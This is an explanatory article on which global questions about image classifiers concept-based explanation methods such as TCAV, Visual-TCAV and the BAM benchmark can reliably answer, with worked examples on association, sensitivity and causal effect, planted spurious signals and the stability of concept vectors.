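# Which global questions about image classifiers concept-based explanations can reliably answer

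## Questions about a whole classifier and what makes an answer reliable

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as arthritic knee and healthy knee. Almost every classifier in use is a neural network, which learns to do this from pictures that people have labelled. Nobody writes down the rule it learns, and sometimes that rule is not the one its builders intended. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network that learned to detect hip fractures and relied on the type of scanner used to take the X-ray.

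Concept-based explanations describe such a rule in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of images that people can name, such as an object, part of an object, a colour, a texture, a type of scene or an attribute like smiling. People mainly use these explanations to answer global questions, which are about how a classifier behaves over a whole class or dataset. For example, "Does the fracture detector use the scanner type?" is a global question, whereas "Why did it find a fracture in this X-ray?" is about a single image.

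The network receives a picture $x$ as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) uses $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. The network computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activations and written $f^{[\ell]}(x)$ for layer $\ell$. A layer with 512 units therefore represents every picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space describes a change that can raise some units, lower others and leave the rest alone. If pictures with stripes are mostly on one side of the space and pictures without stripes are mostly on the other, the direction from the pictures without stripes to those with stripes can represent "stripes" and is called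 a concept vector.

### Why explanations of single images do not add up

The explanations engineers use mostly concern one image at a time. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that mattered for one prediction. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners about how they would check a computer vision model before release. The practitioners mentioned no explainability method other than saliency maps, except for one who also used a plot that groups similar images.

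Engineers value these maps, but they struggle to get from a handful of them to a verdict on the model. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five engineers about this. One had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could consider only a few "major" ones. Another wished he could check the map for every case and in practice looked at one inaccurate category, or less. An engineer who worked on face detection called the showing of good and bad maps "cherry picking", because nobody can tell whether the chosen cases represent a pattern or noise. Another research engineer missed any measure of how much a detected problem matters over the whole dataset. (Five people is a small sample, but the complaints are specific.)

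Software could generate and store all the maps, but that would solve only part of the problem. A map shows which region of an image influenced the prediction, without identifying what in that region the classifier used. If it highlights the cactus under a Gila woodpecker, the classifier may be using the cactus, the colour green or a spiny texture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that none of the map methods tested helped people understand a model's failures, and suggests that this missing information is the likely reason. This hypothesis is plausible for cases such as cat and dog breeds, where the map may highlight the ears whichever breed the model predicts.

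Someone also has to name what each map highlights and count the pictures in which each thing is highlighted. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), some practitioners said they would like this count, for example that the model used pixels showing a cactus for 80% of the pictures classified as Gila woodpecker. When 18 practitioners then tried a debugging tool in the same project, some formed a wrong belief about a feature from very few pictures, did not check it further, and planned a repair based on it.

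Explanations of a whole class can also confuse the effects of concepts that tend to appear together. Across thousands of images, for example, cars often appear with bicycles, so a summary can attribute the effect of one to the other. This problem doesn't arise for a single image, because its pixels determine the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, therefore consider global explanations much more prone to this error.

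### What people ask

Seven types of global question recur in research papers and in practice:

- Does class K depend on attribute A? An auditor may want to know whether an ambulance classifier uses the red cross on the vehicle, an example from Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, which introduced the crowdsourced method SECA.
- Does the class depend on the background? A common example is whether a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves.
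- Which attributes matter most? For a classifier that sorts faces into male and female, does smiling matter more than baldness?
- Does A matter apart from its companions? Bicycles and cars often share a street scene. Would the bicycle score change if somebody edited out the cars?
- Which combinations of attributes are needed for a class, or enough for it? Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, a query interface for explanations, give the example of a user who asks which features are necessary for "bedroom".
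- Which concepts make up a class? An engineer may expect "kitchen" to rest on ovens and stoves, and want to see what it rests on in this network.
- Is there a shortcut nobody has named? A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a knee-arthritis model that relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray, and who has no idea that the tag matters.

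The types sound alike but need different evidence. For instance, a ranking of single attributes can be useless for the question about combinations. Suppose a classifier predicts a class when a face has either a hat or eyeglasses but not both, and each occurs independently on half the faces. Someone who knows only about the hat, or only about the eyeglasses, can guess the prediction correctly just 50% of the time, while someone who knows about both can always work it out. Yeh and colleagues use the general form of this case, in which all $m$ features suffice but any $m-1$ of them don't help predict the class.

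The list can be checked against two studies of users' questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) sorted questions about AI products in general into nine categories, including a model's training data, output and performance. The 2023 interview study built a similar bank for computer vision. Its entries cover whether a model relies on a given feature, what it uses to assign a class, what its top features or rules are, how it weighs them, and whether it has "unknown unknowns". Seventeen of the 18 people interviewed brought up problems with a model's features. The question about companions does not appear explicitly. The closest entries are what-if questions, such as what the model would predict if a sample changed. The absence may suggest that people who ask whether a model "uses" a feature often haven't noticed that the question has more than one meaning.

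The SECA researchers also distinguish between validation and exploration. In validation, someone tests a precise hypothesis, such as whether the model relies on the cross and the flashing lights or on the blue sky. In exploration, someone wants to find out what the model relies on without a candidate in mind. A method can do well at validation and badly at exploration. If it can only test concepts that people supply, it can't reveal that a model relies on the hospital tag unless someone thinks to test for it.

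The interviews suggest that practitioners are weak at both. Only three of the 18 people in the 2023 study tested their hypotheses about features by finding or altering pictures to isolate the feature. Participants more often changed something, retrained the model and looked for an improvement. In the 2022 tool study, one participant decided from a few pictures that the model was biased towards colour for most bird species, looked at more species, saw colour again and stopped. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias. Participants also tended to forget that a model can be accurate on a class while relying on the wrong features.

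### Two families of methods

Annotation-based methods need people to label images, or parts of images, with concepts. The researcher then runs the classifier on these labelled images, called the probe dataset, and relates its behaviour to the labels. The probe images are usually not the training images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by which ones have concept labels. The most common one, Broden, combines four image collections and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts.

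The simplest method in this family records which concepts each probe picture contains and fits a weighted sum of those concepts to the classifier's predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues show such an explanation for "bedroom" with 37 terms, with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the best-known method in the family, instead builds a concept vector from example pictures and measures how sensitive the class's score is to it.

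Semantic-feature methods first take features out of the model, such as recurring image patches or directions in a layer, and then look for their meaning. ACE, an early example, cuts pictures into segments, clusters similar ones, and leaves a person to recognise what each cluster has in common. The person can fail to recognise it. The SECA paper describes an ACE cluster with patches of grey water, grey shark fin and grey shark stomach, which might stand for sharks or just for grey.

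Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP map pictures and phrases into a shared space, where a picture lies near phrases that describe it. A phrase like "photo of a person smiling" can then replace a set of labelled pictures, or serve as the name for a feature that a method has extracted from a classifier.

This has made the families harder to tell apart. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP, an image-text model, where older methods used human labels. The method turns a phrase into a vector, retrieves the 50 pictures that match it best, and finds the patches in each picture that match the phrase unusually well (more than 1.5 standard deviations above that picture's average, or about 7% of the patches). It then hides those patches and records how far the predicted probability falls. Replacing the labels this way introduces the image-text model's own confusions. Tokas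 and colleagues point out that such a model may give "baldness" and "male" similar vectors, so they add a step that forces the vectors apart.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

"The class depends on hats" can be a claim about data, the inside of a network, or an experiment. One of these claims can be true of a classifier while another is false.

Association means that the concept and the prediction occur together in the data. One can measure it as the difference between how often the model predicts the class when the concept is present and when it is absent. This measurement needs only labels and predictions, and it does not show that the model uses the concept.

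Sensitivity means the change in the class score for a small step along the concept's direction inside the model. For a concept vector $c$ in layer $\ell$ it is the slope

$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial f^{[\ell]}(x)} \cdot c.$$

Effect means the change in the output when one removes the concept from the image, or adds it, with all else kept the same. Goyal and colleagues define it as an average over images $I$,

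$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

where $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the picture, as opposed to selecting pictures that already have it.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A classifier predicts a certain class exactly when a face has eyeglasses and ignores everything else. Of 1,000 faces, half have eyeglasses. Hats appear on 90% of the faces with eyeglasses and on 10% of the rest.

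| | Hat | No hat |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses (model predicts the class) | 450 | 50 |
| No eyeglasses (model does not) | 50 | 450 |

The model puts 450 of the 500 faces with hats in the class (90%), and 50 of the 500 without hats (10%). Most analysts would call this difference of 80 percentage points a very strong association. But removing the hats from the 500 faces that have them has zero effect, because the 450 with eyeglasses stay in the class and the other 50 stay out. Removing the eyeglasses flips the prediction on every face that had them.

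The size of the association depends partly on the probe dataset. If only 100 of the 1,000 faces had eyeglasses, and hats still appeared on 90% of those faces and 10% of the rest, then 180 faces would have hats and the model would put 90 of them in the class. The share of faces with hats that the model puts in the class would drop from 90% to 50%, although the classifier is the same and the effect of hats is still zero.

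Sensitivity in this example depends on how one computes the hat vector. Suppose a layer has just two units, the first at 1 for eyeglasses and the second at 1 for hats, and the class score equals the first unit. Suppose also that the hat vector is the average activations of the hat pictures minus the average of the others. In the balanced set of 1,000 faces, the hat pictures average (0.9, 1) and the others (0.1, 0), so the vector is (0.8, 1). A small step along it raises the class score on every picture, although hats have no effect on the score. If hats and eyeglasses had occurred independently in the example pictures, the vector would have been (0, 1) and the slope exactly zero. A better fitting procedure could find (0, 1) even from pictures where hats and eyeglasses usually occur together, because the second unit alone separates the two sets. In a real layer, many units may respond to both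 hats and eyeglasses, so even a better procedure is not guaranteed to find a vector for hats alone.

Goyal and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so switching a bar's colour did not change its prediction. TCAV still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. When the colours were balanced between the classes, the score was zero. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation probably caused the high score, which could happen through a tilted concept vector like the one above.

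Someone who asks whether a model "uses" something is usually asking about its effect on the model's output. Association can still be the right quantity for some purposes, such as a fairness audit. If the class in the example led to refusal at a border gate, people with hats would be refused far more often than others, whatever the mechanism, and the audit should report that difference.

A concept's effect is hard to measure because everything else in the image must stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that measuring the effect of maleness on a "doctor" classifier would ideally mean replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Some concepts exclude each other, so nobody can change one alone. Cruder edits also introduce other changes. For example, covering a mouth with a black patch removes the smile but also adds the patch. *Hide and Seek* has seven ways to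 fill the hidden region and keeps the one that best removes the concept, as measured by SigLIP.

### Four tests of an answer

An answer to a global question can be trusted if the method finds a dependence that is known to exist, reports none where none exists, and gives the same answer with another reasonable choice of example images, and if the person who reads the answer understands it correctly.

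Checking whether an explanation finds real dependences and avoids reporting absent ones requires cases where the truth is known, which it isn't for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore mostly create such cases by altering the training data. In one test in the SECA paper, researchers put a date stamp on pictures of women and a date-and-time stamp on pictures of men, then trained a network to tell women from men. The stamp predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn, so a correct explanation should mention hours and minutes.

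Altering the data makes reliance likely but not certain, as the coloured bars show, so a careful experiment includes a check that the model relies on the planted signal. The SECA researchers looked for training accuracy close to 1.0, which is weak evidence because a network can fit its training pictures without relying on the planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues use a stricter check, the spurious score. They add the signal to pictures that lack it and that the model does not assign to the associated class, then record the share that switches to that class. They count a model as reliant if its score is above 0.85, and as normal only if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three signals in the study (a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background).

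Adebayo and colleagues measure both missed detections and false alarms by testing models that rely on a planted signal alongside normal ones. For detection, they compare a reliant model's explanation with an ideal one that marks only the planted signal. For false alarms, they give both models pictures containing the signal and compare the two explanations. If these look alike, a user would see the same warning whether or not the model had the fault. Saliency methods did raise such false alarms in their experiments, which tests on faulty models alone would not have revealed.

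Tests with planted signals probably make most methods look more reliable than they are. A hospital tag is compact, visible and decisive, but the features that classifiers normally depend on often have none of these properties. Failing such a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and edit the test pictures. Tokas and colleagues took ordinary face classifiers, blacked out each of 26 attributes along existing outlines, and treated the average fall in probability over 100 pictures as the true answer. This measures each attribute's effect directly, but it still has the black-patch problem and may favour methods that also work by hiding parts of a picture. They acknowledge that the test resembles their own method and ran an additional experiment to address this.

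Stability is easier to test because the test needs no known answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues built concept vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same scene classifier from two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The two vectors for a concept had an average similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, even though the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well. Tokas and colleagues object to concept vectors because changing the example images changes the vector but not the model's outputs. How much this counts against a method depends on whether both sets of images were reasonable choices. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data.

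Finding out whether people read explanations correctly requires experiments with people. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants and found that they recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when an explanation used 8 concepts, and 57% when it used 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, against 60% for people who saw only example pictures, a small gap given how widely individuals varied. More expert readers also make mistakes. In the 2022 tool study, some practitioners assumed that anything a map highlighted on a correctly classified bird must be a good feature, and anything it highlighted on a misclassified bird a bad one. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment after seeing its explanations. They told one of two groups about possible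 spurious signals and left the other to notice them unprompted.

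## Does the classifier use the caption or the object

The simplest global question is about one attribute and one class. Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and many of the photographs have the class name printed at the bottom. The classifier could recognise a cab from the vehicle or from the word "cab", and it could be highly accurate on similar photographs either way. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set up this case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to test TCAV, which they introduced in the same paper.

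### How TCAV turns pictures into a score

TCAV needs a trained network, a class and example pictures of a concept. To find out whether a network's "zebra" score is sensitive to stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, which don't have to be zebras, and random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search.

The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Fitting it means finding a vector $c$ and a number $b$ such that

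$$f^{[\ell]}(x) \cdot c + b > 0$$

for the striped photographs and not for the random ones. The points where the left-hand side equals zero form a flat boundary. The vector $c$ is the normal to this boundary, which means that it is at right angles to it, and it points towards the striped side. TCAV uses it as the concept vector.

The analyst then takes pictures of the class, here zebras, and computes for each one the slope of the class score along $c$. This slope, written $S_k(x)$ and also called the directional derivative, is the sensitivity defined earlier. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ for which it is positive:

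$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

In an invented example with 100 zebra photographs, the slope is positive for 87, so the score is 0.87. A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score on almost every picture, and a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means the step lowers the zebra score. But a score of 0 can also come from a concept that has no effect, because a slope of zero does not count as positive.

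Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets, so the analyst has to check that 0.87 isn't an accident. To do this, they fit the concept vector many times, each time with the same striped photographs and a new random set, and compute a score for each vector. Kim and colleagues typically did this 500 times and used a t-test to compare the scores with 0.5. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors fitted to two random sets of pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) also uses random vectors, with 30 vectors per concept and a threshold of $p < 0.01$.

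The choice matters. Say the 30 striped vectors have a mean score of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and 30 random vectors have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Then

$$t = \frac{0.87 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.04^2/30 + 0.20^2/30}} \approx 10,$$

which is far past the threshold. With a mean of 0.56 instead, $t$ would be about 1.6 and the concept would fail, but a test against a fixed 0.5 would give about 8 and the concept would pass. With 500 vectors of each kind, 0.56 would pass both tests. So a significant result means only that the scores differ from chance, and with enough runs a tiny difference will do.

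Repeated runs are necessary even for a rough reading. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The variance of the score doesn't always fall this way, because slopes near zero can keep switching sign. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance as $1/s$.

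### Cabs, cucumbers and captions

For the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how reliable the captions were. In one version, the caption always matched the class. In another, with 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". They fitted one vector to pictures of the object and another to pictures in which all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled.

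Each network was tested on pictures without captions, and if its accuracy stayed high, it was taken to be using the object. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs, and the object's TCAV score was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the object's TCAV score rose with it.

This experiment is decent evidence that TCAV can detect when a classifier uses an object, but its ground truth is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify the image from the vehicle alone. The network might still use the caption when there is one, and finding out would have required a test with false captions.

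The paper also reports a study of 50 people, recruited online, who each looked at saliency maps from one of the same networks. They rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

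Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, later wrote that people were "almost always" right when they saw TCAV scores, but the original paper reports no such test. Its 50 participants saw only saliency maps, and the paper compares their ratings with the TCAV scores themselves. It seems plausible that people would do well with a chart that gives a number for the caption and another for the object, but the study doesn't show this. Reading the scores correctly also wouldn't help if the scores were wrong.

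Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight. An answer about one attribute and one class can therefore be useful, although nobody checked whether removing the aneurysms changed the predictions.

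### A direction without a size

TCAV counts positive slopes and ignores how steep they are. If a step towards "striped" raised the zebra score by a millionth on all 100 pictures, the TCAV score would be 1.0, the same as if the step doubled the zebra score on each one. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for "golf ball" even if dimples contributed far more.

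In a stricter version of the caption experiment, each class had its own tag, a letter in a coloured square: "T" for taxis, "C" for cucumbers and "Z" for zebras. Five networks were trained, each on a dataset in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures had the tag. Each network was then tested on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber with a "T". A network should still classify these correctly if it relies on the object, and fail if it relies on the tag.

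Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks misclassified as taxis. TCAV gave the expected result for the network trained without tags, with high scores for the objects and no positive sensitivity to the tags. For the other four networks, the scores were high for both objects and tags, although the networks differed a lot in how much they relied on each. In most cases, TCAV would have indicated that a network used the tag, but not whether the tag or the object decided the prediction.

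The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TCAV. De Santis and colleagues computed their own measure in the last convolutional layer, which is separated from the final stage only by an averaging step. Nicolson and colleagues leave out layers followed only by linear steps, because the slope is then the same for every picture and each vector's TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. If the TCAV scores for the tags also came from the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer might have shown more gradation, though it still wouldn't have shown size.

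Visual-TCAV, the replacement that De Santis and colleagues propose, gives each concept an amount. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. The method works as follows:

- It subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures, and averages the result over positions. This gives a weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$.
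- It uses the weights to draw a map $M$ of where in the picture the concept occurs.
- It moves the activations in a straight line from all zeros to their actual values and adds up the slopes of the class score on the way. This technique, integrated gradients, gives each channel a share $G_{u,i}$ of the class score at each position $u$.
- It adds up the shares, weighted by the concept's channels and its location:

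$$a = \sum_u M_u \sum_i p_i \, G_{u,i}.$$

Averaging $a$ over, for example, 200 pictures of a class gives a global answer. In the tag experiment, these average attributions followed the accuracies closely. The network trained on 100% tagged pictures did not use the "Z" and classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, and Visual-TCAV gave the "Z" an attribution of nearly zero. Attributions can't be summed across concepts, because a car and its wheels, for example, share much of the same evidence. The method also keeps only evidence in favour of the class, and De Santis and colleagues have developed it only for convolutional networks.

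Adding up slopes along a path also solves a problem with measuring them at a single point. If a network is already certain, a further step changes little. Schrouff and colleagues note that a step along the concept vector might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and TCAV counts both as one positive slope. Their method, integrated conceptual sensitivity, follows a path from a baseline to the actual activations. With one choice of baseline, the calculation reduces to a subtraction. Writing $a$ for the activations and $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns them into the output for class $k$, the result is

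$$h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda c),$$

the drop in the output when someone takes an amount $\lambda$ of the concept out of the layer. This is close to an effect, except that the change happens to the activations and not to the picture.

A test of the path method used pictures of red and green bars like those of Goyal and colleagues, but made colour independent of orientation. The network classified orientation with 100% accuracy on test pictures, and colour could not have helped it do so. TCAV still found colour significant in two of three layers, while the path method did not. The slopes for colour were smaller than those for orientation, a difference TCAV cannot detect. Such false alarms are usually attributed to a correlation between the irrelevant and relevant attributes in training, but that explanation doesn't apply here.

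### What the vector stands for

All these methods assume that the vector labelled "striped" represents stripes. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes in which they controlled every colour, shape and texture, and with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Vectors for the same concept can produce opposite results in different layers. In a network trained on Elements, the score for "cross" in the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. In a late layer of an ImageNet network, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tiger and leopard, while in earlier layers they appeared to have no effect. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens with a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same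 side of the random vectors and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet. But for 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements, and 14% in ImageNet, it was 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

They also prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every picture only if the steps between the layers are linear, apart from a possible repeating component that a real network is unlikely to have. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. This makes it hard to expect vectors from different layers to agree. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) respond by merging the vectors from all layers into one, which makes the scores vary much less. But the merged vector could be consistently wrong, so agreement produced by the method is weaker evidence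 than agreement between separate tests.

A vector can also mix concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red, and asked which concepts mattered for "striped triangles". The scores were high for stripes, triangles and red. They consider it unlikely that the network used red, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. But with no red squares or circles in the data, a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would have made no mistakes either. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had clearly moved closer together, so the score for red could be high either because the network used red or because the vector for "red" partly represented triangles.

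The same thing happens with real photographs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", which often appear on the same faces, have very similar vectors. It proposes a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles, but warns that if the penalty is too strong, the vectors would no longer match their concepts.

The accuracy of the linear classifier, the usual check on a concept vector, doesn't show whether the vector detects the concept or its surroundings. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted a normal vector for "horse" and collected 50 pictures without horses that it classified as horses. They then fitted a second vector using these pictures, and none of horses, as the positive examples. Over 148 concepts, these second vectors detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with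 81% for the normal ones. The two vectors for each concept had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Much of what a normal vector detects is apparently the concept's surroundings.

A concept vector can also encode position. If the stripes in the example pictures are all on the left, the vector can come to represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues show this by splitting the vector into one piece per image position and plotting the length of each piece. This dependence on position can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", scores were high with vectors for stripes on the left and often no different from chance with vectors for stripes on the right, which correctly indicated that the network used position.

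They recommend computing vectors in several layers, checking whether the similarities between vectors of related concepts make sense, and plotting the dependence on position. They tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. The linear classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random photographs as the negative set, and 60–75% accurate with photographs in which doctors had marked the concept as absent. The TCAV scores looked good, in that many agreed across layers and irregular features had high scores for "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect.

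Comparing the vectors undermined this. With the better negative set, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The vector for "regular vascular structures", for instance, was positively similar only to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the vectors didn't represent their labels and that nobody should interpret the scores. The vectors for a ruler in the photograph, a possible shortcut, were accurate, but the ruler's measured influence on "malignant" was positive in one layer and negative in another. I think the medical concepts are more worrying, because an analyst who checked only that the results were significant and plausible would have reported that the network reasons like a doctor.

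### Pictures that differ only in the concept

Improving the example pictures addresses the mixing more directly than improving the calculation. Visual-TCAV can't repair a mixed vector, such as the hat vector (0.8, 1) from the invented faces. The eyeglasses unit gets all the credit for the class score, and the hat vector gives that unit a weight of 0.8, so hats would receive 80% of the credit, ignoring the location map.

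If the example pictures showed the same faces with and without a hat, the vector would not include eyeglasses, and hats would get no credit. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) comes close to this by computing a "dog" vector from 100 scenes with a dog and 100 scenes without any added object. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a driving simulator to produce street scenes that differ in only one concept, because no dataset of real traffic scenes offers such pairs.

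Ordinary photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in the concept. Even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 differ in style and stroke width. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore pairs pictures so as to minimize the total distance between their internal representations. This works to the extent that pictures with similar representations are also alike in everything except the concept, an assumption that mixing puts in doubt.

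An analyst who has exact pairs can also skip the vector and measure the effect directly, by running the classifier on both pictures in each pair and recording how the output changes. TCAV is then mainly useful for screening many attributes with little effort, or for testing attributes that someone can illustrate with examples but can't edit into pictures of the class.

### When to trust a yes or a no

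A yes answer is most credible for an attribute that example pictures can isolate, such as a printed tag. The vector should detect the attribute in new pictures (Nicolson and colleagues mostly required 90% accuracy), including pictures that separate it from attributes it usually appears with, such as hats without eyeglasses. Its scores should also fall on the same side of the random vectors' scores in several layers. Even then, the bars show that an attribute with no role in the prediction can have a significant score, so the analyst also needs to measure how much the attribute affects predictions. This is easy for a caption, because the analyst can put false captions on a few hundred pictures and count how many predictions change.

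Concluding that the classifier does not use an attribute requires a concept vector that detects the attribute at least as well as one used to conclude that it does, because a poor vector may miss an attribute that the network represents non-linearly. A TCAV score near 0.5 can also result from influences that cancel out. This can happen with the classifier that accepts faces with either a hat or eyeglasses but not both. Among the faces it accepts, a step towards "hat" should make acceptance more likely for those with a hat and less likely for those with eyeglasses. If there are equally many of each, the TCAV score for hats will be about 0.5, although adding or removing a hat changes every prediction.

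## Does the classifier depend on the background

To measure whether a classifier depends on the background, an analyst first has to define "background". Example pictures can illustrate a concept like stripes, but backgrounds have no common look. A truck may stand in front of a wall, a forest or the sea. The analyst can treat particular scenes, such as snow or bamboo forest, as separate concepts, or count everything outside the object's outline as background. Using separate scenes can reveal which surroundings matter, but only among those someone thought to name. Using the outline includes the whole background, but doesn't distinguish between water, twigs and sky.

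### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim, who helped develop TCAV, tested explanation methods on pictures with a known object and a known background. Their dataset, BAM, has 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted at random positions into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures, so knowing the scene doesn't help in guessing the object. Yang and Kim trained one network on the 100,000 pictures to name the object and another to name the scene.

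Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing among 10 classes would give. Replacing the scenes with grey lowered the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 9.8%. Neither network lost accuracy under the opposite change. The object network reached 93.1% with the scenes replaced by grey, and the scene network reached 95.5% with the objects removed. These last two figures are more informative, because no network can identify an object that isn't in the image.

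A good method should therefore give objects more importance in the object network than in the scene network. The model contrast score measures this:

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X) - G_c(f_2, X).$$

Here $G_c(f, X)$ is the importance, from 0 to 1, that the method assigns to concept $c$ in network $f$, averaged over correctly classified pictures $X$. The network that relies on $c$ more is $f_1$. For a saliency map, $G_c$ is the average brightness inside the object's outline, and for TCAV it is the TCAV score. A method that assigns objects 0.8 in the object network and 0.3 in the scene network has a contrast of 0.5. If it assigns them 0.6 in both, the contrast is zero, even if its maps trace the objects closely. TCAV had the highest contrast, closely followed by the saliency method Grad-CAM.

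Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks for which a dog was less and less informative. For the first, they pasted a dog into every bamboo forest and no other scene. For the second, they pasted dogs into two of the ten scene classes, and so on up to all ten. They then tested each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog:

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
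|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

TCAV's scores followed the drops in accuracy more closely than any other method's, again with Grad-CAM close behind. But the drops fell into two groups. Six networks lost 14 to 21 points without the dog, and the other four lost 2 at most. A method could therefore correlate well with the drops just by separating the networks that use the dog from those that don't. This may be why De Santis and colleagues, whose networks relied on tags to very different degrees, got a less favourable result.

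BAM also provides less evidence about backgrounds than its design suggests, because both tests scored objects. Nobody computed a vector for "bedroom" and checked whether its score was low in the object network, which an auditor asking about backgrounds would want to know. The contrast also requires comparing networks, and an auditor usually has only one. Two other BAM measures count false alarms in a single network, but they compare explanations of individual pictures, so they can't be applied to TCAV.

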